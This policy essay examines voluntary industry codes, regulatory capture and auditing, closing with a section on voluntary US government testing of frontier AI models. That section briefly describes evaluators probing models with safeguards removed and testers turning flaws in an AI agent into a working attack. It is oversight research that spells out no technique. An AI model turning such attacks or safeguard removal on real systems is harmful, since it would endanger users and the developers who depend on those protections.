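In December 2013 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) announced talks on the commercial use of facial recognition. This technology measures a face and compares the result with stored measurements, often from a distance and without the person noticing. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the goal was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Companies could choose whether to sign, but the FTC could hold those that did to their promises, as it could under Safe Harbor.

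Technology companies, trade groups, consumer groups and academics attended the first meeting, in February 2014, and government experts gave some of the technical presentations. Participants soon disagreed about what to discuss. Next TV's *NTIA: Facial Recognition Guidelines Should Focus on Commercial Use* reports that Chris Calabrese of the American Civil Liberties Union said his consent to a company's use of facial recognition data would depend partly on what the police do with it. NTIA limited the talks to commercial use.

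Broadcasting & Cable's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions* reported that two questions were still open after the December 2014 meeting. One was whether to exempt systems that companies use against fraud and theft. The other was whether companies would otherwise need a person's permission before using facial recognition, or could use it until the person objected.

The talks broke down over when a company needs a person's permission to identify them. The advocates proposed what they thought was an easy case, in which a company identifies a woman by name as she walks down a public street, and she has never heard of the company. Industry representatives would not agree that the company needed her permission, and they could not agree on any other situation in which it would. In June 2015, after 16 months and about a dozen meetings, all nine advocates who had taken part from the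 beginning walked out. In a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), they questioned whether such talks could produce effective privacy rules.

Industry groups had some reasonable objections to a general consent rule. Eggerton's *NetChoice Praises NTIA Facial Recognition Effort* reports that NetChoice, a trade association, opposed requiring people to get written consent from friends and family before tagging them in personal photo albums. But a rule could exempt family albums and still cover strangers on the street. AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) cites an industry statement that agreement was still possible on notice, data security and control over data sharing.

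The advocates' demand was not unusual. The Intercept (2015) reported that Illinois and Texas already required consent, which gave about one in eight Americans a legal right to it. In July 2015, GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* found that most of the voluntary guidelines then proposed or in development called for consent before a company identified someone from an anonymous image.

Alvaro Bedoya, who represented a Georgetown University privacy center, blamed the trade associations for industry's refusal. Most of the industry representatives worked for associations, he argued, and an association has no customers to lose. But according to The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can't save you from corporate eyes* (2015), he also said that representatives of Facebook and Microsoft had rejected the rule, so the absence of companies can't be the whole explanation. A company that is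 happy to ask for consent today may also not want to promise the FTC that it always will.

### What the remaining parties published

NTIA said the talks had made progress and continued them without the nine advocates. In June 2016 the remaining participants agreed on a document of about three pages, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*. It has no consent rule. Most of its recommendations begin by saying that companies "are encouraged to" take a step, such as telling customers that a building uses facial recognition. It also encourages companies that identify people to let those people control whether their data goes to an outside firm that doesn't already have it.

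A chain of shops that scans every face at the door to spot known shoplifters falls outside the recommendations, which exclude security uses. If the chain scans faces to greet rich customers by name, the recommendations encourage it to put up a sign. It would break no promise by ignoring this advice, so the FTC would have little to enforce. The drafting was also careless. One footnote tells companies to consider the type of "personal wellness data" they hold, which seems to be left over from a document on another subject.

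The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) said that the recommendations gave businesses "scant guidance" and individuals no real protection. The Interactive Advertising Bureau was more positive in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, saying that 28 months of discussion had left its members better informed, but the talks were supposed to produce an enforceable code.

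A year earlier, Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation had attributed the failure to companies' lack of incentive to accept anything that might limit their business (Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA*). Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, developed this idea using the legal theory of penalty defaults, which are rules that apply when the parties fail to agree and are unpleasant enough to make the better-informed side reveal what it knows and bargain. In most of the country, a company that walked away from the facial recognition talks faced no such rule. Kaminski added that companies might see the talks themselves as the penalty, since the talks could add to the few obligations they had.

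### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a web browser setting. When a user turned it on, the browser added a signal, "DNT: 1", to every request it sent. If the user opened a news site, the signal reached both the site and the advertising companies whose content appeared on the page. The signal did not block anything, so its effect depended on what those companies chose to do.

In December 2010 FTC staff backed the idea, and members of Congress soon introduced bills to require something like it. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up a group of browser makers, advertisers, researchers and privacy advocates to define the signal. In February 2012 the main advertising coalition promised at a White House event that its members would begin to honor the signal.

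The group easily agreed on how a browser should send the signal but could not agree on what "track" meant. Advertisers were willing to stop using a person's browsing history to choose her ads, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research and counting how often she had seen an ad. Advocates wanted most data collection across websites to stop, because a company that keeps a person's browsing history can find other uses for it later. Under the advertisers' definition, a user might see fewer ads for shoes she had looked at, while the same companies kept recording which sites she visited.

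Microsoft made the dispute worse in 2012 by announcing that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that they would ignore a signal the user had not chosen, because it was not evidence of what the user wanted. Fairfield (2013) argued in *Do-Not-Track as Default* that a default was the most effective way to give users the privacy they wanted. Both sides had a point, because most people never change a setting, so whoever chose the default would effectively choose for them. Advertisers who might have tolerated losing a few determined users now stood to lose far more.

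The advertising coalition left the W3C group in September 2013. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard and there was little sign that more would. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal.

A similar signal has since done better with laws behind it. Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, tells a website not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims, including that it had failed to honor the signal. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, has counted seven state privacy laws that require companies to honor such opt-out requests. The laws set penalties and defined what users could refuse, so companies and their critics no longer had to agree on what "tracking"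 meant.

### Dutch codes with a law behind them

Dutch privacy law was deliberately vague. For instance, a company could use personal data only in ways "compatible" with the purpose for which it had collected the data. The law did not make clear whether a company that owned both a bank and an insurer could use what it knew about its bank customers to sell them insurance, and the data protection authority had no power to settle the question by issuing binding regulations.

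Instead, a trade association could draft a code for its sector. The Netherlands Bankers Association, for example, gave the work to a committee of mostly lawyers. The association worked out how its members used data, identified the unclear points in the law, proposed answers and negotiated them with the authority. If the authority approved the code, companies that followed it had a legal safe harbor. If a sector failed to write one, the justice ministry could write rules for it, though it rarely did.

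Dennis Hirsch, an American law professor, studied this system in 2010. By then the authority had approved codes for twenty sectors, including insurers and private investigators. Hirsch conducted 26 interviews and examined five of the codes in depth. He asked how the parties had negotiated, whether the rules were good, whether companies obeyed them, and why the Dutch had chosen this method.

The codes' main benefit was practical guidance. A former official of the authority told Hirsch that companies needed to know whether they could keep data for two years or ten, and that the codes provided such details. Negotiating a code also let companies and officials discuss what the law meant. Hirsch found that codes also helped with conflicts between privacy law and other statutes, which he had not expected.

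Enforcement was weaker. Trade associations have the same conflict of interest as paid certifiers, and officials who have spent months building a friendly relationship with an industry may not want to damage it. The Dutch authority also lacked a general power to fine companies for privacy violations until 2016. Hirsch's first recommendation for improving such a system was to require third-party audits. He also wanted more input from outside groups and protection for new companies, because established competitors might otherwise burden them with self-serving rules.

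Hirsch called his study partial, and it probably shows the system at its best. He chose some of the most developed codes. He spoke to ten industry representatives but only two privacy advocates, and the authority let him interview just one current official. Interviews can show whether the participants found a code useful, but not whether it made anyone's data safer.

### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

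The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Dutch law in 2018, requires someone to monitor compliance with each code. Under Article 40, an industry association drafts the code and submits it to a national data protection authority, which approves the code if it has enough safeguards. If the code covers activities in several countries, the authority must first get an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit. The EU has since also used an industry code for general-purpose AI, under a different law.

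The EU Cloud Code of Conduct applies to companies that store or process data for other organizations, such as a provider that keeps a hospital's patient files on its servers. Work on it began in the early 2010s, and the Belgian authority approved it in May 2021. A provider signs up particular services instead of its whole business, and a public register lists those services.

Article 41 requires an accredited body to monitor a code that private companies follow. For the cloud code, this is SCOPE Europe, a private organization in Brussels. The body must prove its independence and expertise to the authority, decide which companies are eligible, review them regularly and handle complaints. If the hospital complains that its provider has broken the code and the body agrees, it must act, which can include suspending or excluding the provider. It must also tell the authority what it did and why.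 If it fails to do so, the authority can fine it up to €10 million or 2 percent of its turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can also withdraw the body's accreditation if it no longer meets the requirements.

The authority can also investigate the provider directly. Membership of a code counts as evidence of compliance, and the authority must consider it when setting a fine, but it does not give the provider immunity. These terms are stricter than those of the American children's programs, although the monitored companies still pay for the monitoring. The GDPR does not require the monitoring body to publish its sanctions, so when a service disappears from the register, customers may not know whether the provider left or the monitoring body expelled it.

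These requirements may have made codes harder to set up. Hunton reports that the Dutch authority announced its first approval of a code under the GDPR, for the technology sector, in August 2020. That was more than two years after the regulation took effect.

### Does the threat of a law make companies bargain?

A simple model makes the claim easier to test. Suppose a law would cost an industry L, a negotiated code would cost it C and prevent the law, and the failure of the talks would raise the chance of the law by p. The industry gains from accepting the code if:

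C < p × L

If the law would cost the industry 10 and the code 3, the industry should agree to the code only if the failure of talks would make the law at least 30 percentage points more likely. During the facial recognition talks, that increase was probably close to zero. By Bedoya's count, Congress had not passed a new consumer privacy protection since 2009. Do Not Track also fits the model, since advertisers made their promise while Congress and the FTC were pressing them and left after the pressure had eased. But Microsoft's default had meanwhile raised the cost of the code, because it could have spread the signal to far more users, so the drop in pressure may not have been the main reason they left.

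The model also explains why some talks succeed without any threat. Carson reports in *Can a Facial Recognition Code of Conduct Be Built for a Technology* that NTIA's earlier talks on mobile apps produced a short privacy notice, and that the software company Intuit developed free code for it. Showing customers a clearer notice costs companies little, while asking permission may mean losing the data of everyone who says no.

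The Dutch codes are weaker evidence that threats work, because the Netherlands already had a privacy law. A bank had to obey the law with or without a code, and the code made that easier. For a company in that position, C may even be negative. The ministry's power to write rules for a sector was a real threat, but the ministry rarely used it, which could mean either that the threat worked or that nobody took it seriously.

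The Dutch talks were also easier because each code covered one sector, often represented by a single association. The facial recognition talks included advertisers, retailers and social networks that used the technology for different things, and NTIA's final document says that detailed practices would not be feasible across so many uses. Dutch associations could also draft a code and negotiate it with the authority before consumer groups became involved. The people most likely to object were absent at the stage when American talks broke down, so a finished Dutch code doesn't prove a better outcome for the public.

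Illinois law, by comparison, requires companies to get consent before collecting face measurements and lets individuals sue. In January 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $550 million to settle such a lawsuit, and later raised the amount to $650 million. The voluntary talks had produced nothing comparable. But industry representatives said in GAO's 2020 report *Facial Recognition Technology* that the law had also kept some companies from testing or offering facial recognition in the state. People in Illinois who would have agreed to its use may therefore have lost the choice.

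## When partnerships work and when industry captures them

Industry groups blocked a consent rule in the facial recognition talks, but this was hardly regulatory capture, because the agency that hosted the talks had no power over the companies. The risk of capture grows once a partnership has real authority, since companies then gain more by steering it.

### How industry gains influence

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation mainly promotes private interests. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* contrasts this theory with the older view that regulation promotes the general welfare. Suppose weakening a safety rule would save five companies $100 million each and cost 100 million customers $5 each. Both sides have $500 million at stake. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but few customers would spend time opposing the change to save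 $5.

Companies also deal with the same agency year after year, while an angry customer usually complains once. Wansley (2019) considers business associations the most important of these concentrated, repeat players. Wansley notes that some scholars have nearly given up on regulation in the public interest, while others think the influence of interest groups is greatly exaggerated.

Dependence on industry information can produce the same result without lobbying. An agency that can't test a product may reject the maker's preferred fix but still be choosing among options the maker proposed.

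An official who hopes for an industry job might go easy on a future employer. But she might also build a reputation for tough, expert work, because companies pay well for people who understand an agency. So a list of officials who later joined the industry doesn't show that they were lenient before they left.

Companies can also influence which questions come up. If a working group on AI spends a year on how to label generated images, it may never discuss dangerous models. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry gains influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy, 10 named influence over academic research, and nine named control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. The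 study collected informed opinion and did not measure how often companies succeed.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss warned against finding capture everywhere and set a demanding test for alleging it. An accuser should explain which policy would have served the public, and show that the actual policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. Abolishing the agency might help under strong capture but would hurt the public under weak capture.

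Without such a test, any friendly contact can look like capture. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) recalls that associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader saw the Food and Drug Administration as controlled by industry, partly because it tried to educate companies instead of punishing them. Yet education may be the quickest way to get a small food company to follow a rule it has misunderstood. Whether the agency's approach harmed the public depends on how the companies responded.

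The evidence in the cyber and privacy cases mostly falls short of this standard. Infrastructure executives were on a council that urged the Department of Homeland Security to exempt its industry partnership from the open-meeting law, which is some evidence of intent. But nobody has shown that the private advice harmed the public, and the secrecy makes it very hard to find out whether it did. The FTC let companies keep paying the certifiers of children's websites, but it gave its reasons and demanded more reporting. Carpenter and Moss's test is fair for accusing officials of capture, but too strict for deciding whether a partnership needs safeguards, because the most secretive partnerships would avoid them most easily.

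### A third party in the game

The obvious defenses against capture can also damage cooperation. If officials change posts every two years, a company has less time to win them over, but also less time to earn their trust. *Tripartism*, by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes this dilemma and proposes giving a public-interest group real power in the process. The proposal is based on a game between a company and a regulator. In this version, the payoffs are invented, with the company's listed first and the official's second.

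| | Official trusts the company | Official enforces every rule strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company evades | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, the company does better by evading and the official does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Both then get 2, although they would each get 3 from compliance and trust. Repeated dealings can solve this problem. The official can begin with trust and become permanently strict if the company evades. A company that evades in the first round then gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it should comply if each round is more than 50 percent likely to be followed by another.

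A long relationship also makes capture easier. Suppose the company hints at a future job, which is worth 3 a round to the official and costs the company almost nothing because it has to hire somebody anyway. If the official ignores the company's evasion, both get 4, an outcome they prefer to honest cooperation but which leaves the public worse off.

A public-interest group can undermine the deal if it can act against the company without the official's help. If the group's lawsuits would reduce the company's payoff from evasion by an average of 2 a round, evasion would leave the company with only 2, less than it would get by complying. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the group to have all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, recommends trying measures that are cheaper and less coercive than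 lawsuits until they fail.

The remedy has weak points. A group that sues over every minor breach would destroy the trust that cooperation depends on, and a group that depends on donations may benefit from public fights. Companies could also try to win the group over. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested letting rival groups compete for the role, but then somebody has to choose among them. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their proposal, argues that they underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups have to exert influence. In cybersecurity, a leak could also help attackers, because the regulator's information includes weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

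### Shared reputation in chemicals and nuclear power

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to join. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed itself. One of the association's board members called the program's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

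King and Lenox used the federal inventory of toxic emissions, which covered 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared facilities of similar size in the same line of business. About 130 of the roughly 1,500 companies belonged to the program in 1990. Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies from the start, much as TRUSTe's seal had attracted less trustworthy websites.

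Members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members, relative to their line of business. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record over time, so they were cautious about saying that the program made members worse. After the program began, the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. The data do not cover accidents or worker safety, where members may have done better, and members may have reported their emissions more accurately. Still, King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up the cleanup.

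The program was also supposed to make companies more open. The association's president had invited the public to "track us", so in 1998 the campaign group PIRG called 187 member facilities with seven basic questions. PIRG reported in *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998) that callers could not reach anyone to answer them at 72 of the facilities.

Nuclear power companies formed a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

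The chemical companies shared a reputation too, so a common fear of disaster can't alone explain the difference. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission inspected both plants and ordered one to shut down. But Rees had no comparison group like King and Lenox's, and stricter government rules after Three Mile Island could explain part of the improvement.

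*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) examined how legal pressure affected American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record. Regular inspections may make a willing company careful, while a company that makes the promise only to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat is gone. The study was not an experiment, and inspectors may have focused on facilities that differed in other ways, but it suggests that self-regulation is least reliable for the companies that most need to improve.

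### The price of a friendly auditor

A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected loss from a violation is greater than the cost of compliance:

p × L > C

A company has a financial reason to comply when pL > C, where p is the chance that someone catches a violation, L is what the company then loses, and C is the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $50 million and auditors catch 20 percent of violations, the loss has to exceed $250 million. If a friendly auditor catches only 2 percent, it has to exceed $2.5 billion.

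The loss can include customers and contracts as well as fines, but few agencies can impose a loss close to $2.5 billion. A small company might go bankrupt long before it paid $250 million, so a larger fine would not deter it further.

Repeated audits make violations harder to hide. Suppose a company can either fix a problem once for $50 million or face five independent yearly audits. A strict auditor who catches 20 percent of violations has a 67 percent chance of catching this one over the five years, so fixing it is cheaper on average if getting caught would cost more than about $74 million. With the friendly auditor, the chance is just under 10 percent and the threshold rises to about $520 million. Five friendly audits are therefore still less likely to catch the violation than one strict audit. Their real chance is probably lower still, because an auditor who overlooks a problem once is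 likely to overlook it again.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether better incentives could make auditors stricter. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year. Auditors needed recertification every two years and could lose their license for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors had probably skipped measurements.

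*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial conducted with the state regulator at 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half the factories for a new system, which assigned each one an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings on surprise visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

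Under the old system, 29 percent of the pollution readings falsely showed that the factory met the legal limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors.

The factories under stricter auditing also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories, mostly in wastewater and mostly at the dirtiest sites. The number of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and the rise was not statistically significant. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories were likely to lose the most from a bad report.

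The trial changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so it can't show which change mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Funds raised for the study paid for the common pool, so the trial did not test whether an industry would accept a permanent levy. The regulator found the results convincing enough to act on. Its 2015 guidelines require auditors to be assigned randomly, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

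Self-reporting by companies causes a similar problem in security regulation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four necessary elements: a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and a way to enforce it. When the health department began auditing companies that had assessed their own protection of medical records, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defense contractors had also vouched for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found gaps such as missing multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

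Independent checks also fail when they are done badly. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, and the companies were certified anyway. A government agency can have authority but lack the capacity to use it. The number of investigators at the health department fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while reported incidents and complaints rose. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produces the best security because too little performance data is public.

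### The cyber and privacy cases compared

The table rates the main cases on six conditions. "Partly" covers limited powers, such as the FTC's ability to sue a company for breaking a voluntary promise. Public-interest seats are formal roles for people who represent neither the government nor the regulated industry. Published results count only if outsiders can use them to judge particular companies.

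| Case | Legal backstop | Funding independent of the companies checked | Power to demand information | Public-interest seats | Published results | Survived a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Services ISAC | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly, with far fewer agency staff |
| Critical infrastructure council | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
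| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| NIST framework | Partly | Yes | No | Partly, through open workshops | No | Yes |
| Electric grid standards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| TRUSTe's website seals | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Children's privacy programs | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Facebook's assessor since 2019 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
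| Safe Harbor for European data | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Yes, until a court ended it |
| Facial recognition talks | No | Yes | No | Yes, until the advocates left | No | Not tested |
| EU Cloud Code of Conduct | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

These ratings are judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because the partnerships do different jobs. For example, a certifier needs a backstop, while a center that shares attack warnings can manage without one.

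The case for a legal backstop is strongest where companies must do something expensive. Power companies kept trees away from their lines much more reliably after the standards became mandatory, and the facial recognition talks, which had no law behind them, produced no consent rule. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which presents King's later conclusions, lists outside pressure as a feature of effective programs, along with impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The pressure may come from campaign groups as well as governments. But a legal backstop works only if somebody enforces it, and the FTC took nine years to bring its first Safe Harbor case.

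There is also strong support for giving outsiders access to information that the company does not control, so that they can check its claims. Edelman used automated tests to find untrustworthy websites carrying TRUSTe's seal, and the State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion in its own logs. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions.

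The evidence on funding is more mixed. The Gujarat trial is good evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors, and TRUSTe's record is consistent with that. Yet Facebook's new assessor found serious gaps while Facebook was paying it. Charges on electricity suppliers fund the grid's standards body, but the federal commission approves the body's budget and can overrule it. A company's power to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one is probably more dangerous than the payment. Industry money may do limited damage if a public authority can remove the auditor, set the terms of the audit and recheck the work.

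The cases provide little evidence about giving public-interest groups a seat in partnerships, because so few partnerships did so. Advocates had a seat in the facial recognition talks but could not sue, so they could do little except leave. Illinois comes closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, since its law lets individuals sue companies over face data. The results there are better evidence for a right to sue than for giving advocates a seat.

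Partnerships were most vulnerable when one official could end them, as happened to the review board and the infrastructure council. A law protects them better unless it has an expiration date. The legal authority for the federal program for securing high-risk chemical plants expired in 2023, according to Mitch and colleagues, and CISA can no longer enforce the program's rules.

### Where the conditions conflict

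Companies share more when their reports stay secret and cannot lead to a fine, but secrecy and leniency also protect careless companies. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects the report but does not excuse the neglect that led to the incident, though an agency may struggle to prove that neglect if it cannot use the report. A partnership can also delay publishing a weakness until the company has fixed it, but the company might then delay the fix to postpone the bad publicity.

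Expertise conflicts with independence in a similar way, as the dispute over competitors on the review board showed. The aviation safety board's rule is a reasonable compromise. It lets companies help establish the facts but not decide the cause.

Strong legal powers can also slow a partnership, because companies fight harder over the wording of rules that carry fines, as they did with the grid's standards. A voluntary group could have published advice in weeks, but many companies could have ignored it. The choice between binding rules and voluntary advice depends on how much harm delay and noncompliance would each cause. Fast voluntary advice was valuable during the Log4j emergency, when most companies wanted to protect themselves anyway. It is much less useful when the safest course would cost a company $50 million and mostly benefit others.

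## Government testing of frontier models by agreement

Before an American company releases a powerful AI model, it can choose to let government scientists try to make the model do dangerous things. It can release the model whatever they find. A small center at NIST, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the Cybersecurity Framework with industry, does most of this work. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

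### How a voluntary test runs

The developer and the center first sign an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in August 2024, and on May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that the center had also renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five developers, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part.

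The developer then gives the center's evaluators access to a model it has not yet released, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. A chatbot with its usual safeguards refuses to help write malicious software, so testing it can't separate what the model can do from how well its refusals work. Without the refusals, evaluators can measure what a criminal could get from a stolen copy, or from a public version whose safeguards he had bypassed. They look mainly at hacking and at biological and chemical weapons.

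Some tests can take place in classified settings. A weapons expert may need classified information to judge whether a model's instructions would work, and she can't type it into an ordinary computer. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through a task force that the center runs.

Finally, the developer hears what the evaluators found and can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or change nothing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no minimum testing period or duty to wait for the results.

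OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center's testers turned the flaws into an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The fix was cheap and protected OpenAI's own customers, so it doesn't show what a developer would do if acting on test results meant a costly delay.

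By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models and others of models already on the market. That total does not measure how often an evaluation led a developer to change anything.

The tests are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. If an agent has to book a flight, a tester who checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake along the way. Evaluators therefore need a record of every step, and under a voluntary agreement they depend on the developer for any part they can't observe directly.

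### What the June 2026 order asks for

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could carry out cyberattacks, made the White House rethink its hands-off approach. Tom's Hardware mentioned reports in early May that officials were considering requiring a review of models before release. Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, raised concerns. The order he signed on June 2 was a scaled-back version, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

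Executive Order 14409 directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Developers and officials can also choose those partners together. A power company, for example, might use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers can use the model.

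All of this is voluntary. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could take part by handing over a model for just two days. It gives officials no new power to delay a release because of what they find. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that its section on model releases does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. That section covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was bad at hacking would not qualify, though the Commerce center could still test it under its own agreement.

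The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could miss risks if a major developer stays out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. The order also provides no new money. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could still become a basis for stronger federal oversight. It may already be less than fully voluntary for companies that sell to the government because, as TechTarget notes, nobody knows whether an agency will hold refusing to take part against a company bidding for a contract.

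The order doesn't name the Commerce center. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA share the lead and have to consult several officials, including NIST's director. Some administration officials thought this gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

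### The block on Anthropic's models

The government soon showed that it could stop a model without using the order. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and Anthropic had to suspend access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later and said Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

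The center had only a small part in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restrictions began, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations had little influence. Transformer wants a stronger center, and its account relies partly on unnamed sources. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that gives Fall a larger role in the talks with Anthropic about restoring access. Both accounts could be true if Fall handled the technical talks while others made the decision.

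In June, then, the government had a legal backstop for frontier AI but had published no standard for when it would use it. Companies that watched Anthropic lose access to its market probably became more willing to cooperate with testers, but they could not learn which test result would lead to a ban, so they had little idea how to avoid one. The public also couldn't tell how much the decision depended on danger. The administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

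### Who directs the center

The center had already lost a director over that dispute. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing where he had worked. An official might reasonably worry about putting a company's former employee in charge of testing its models, but Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, and barring him from Anthropic's tests would have dealt with most of the remaining conflict of interest.

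Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the department had always understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the center's acting head since then.

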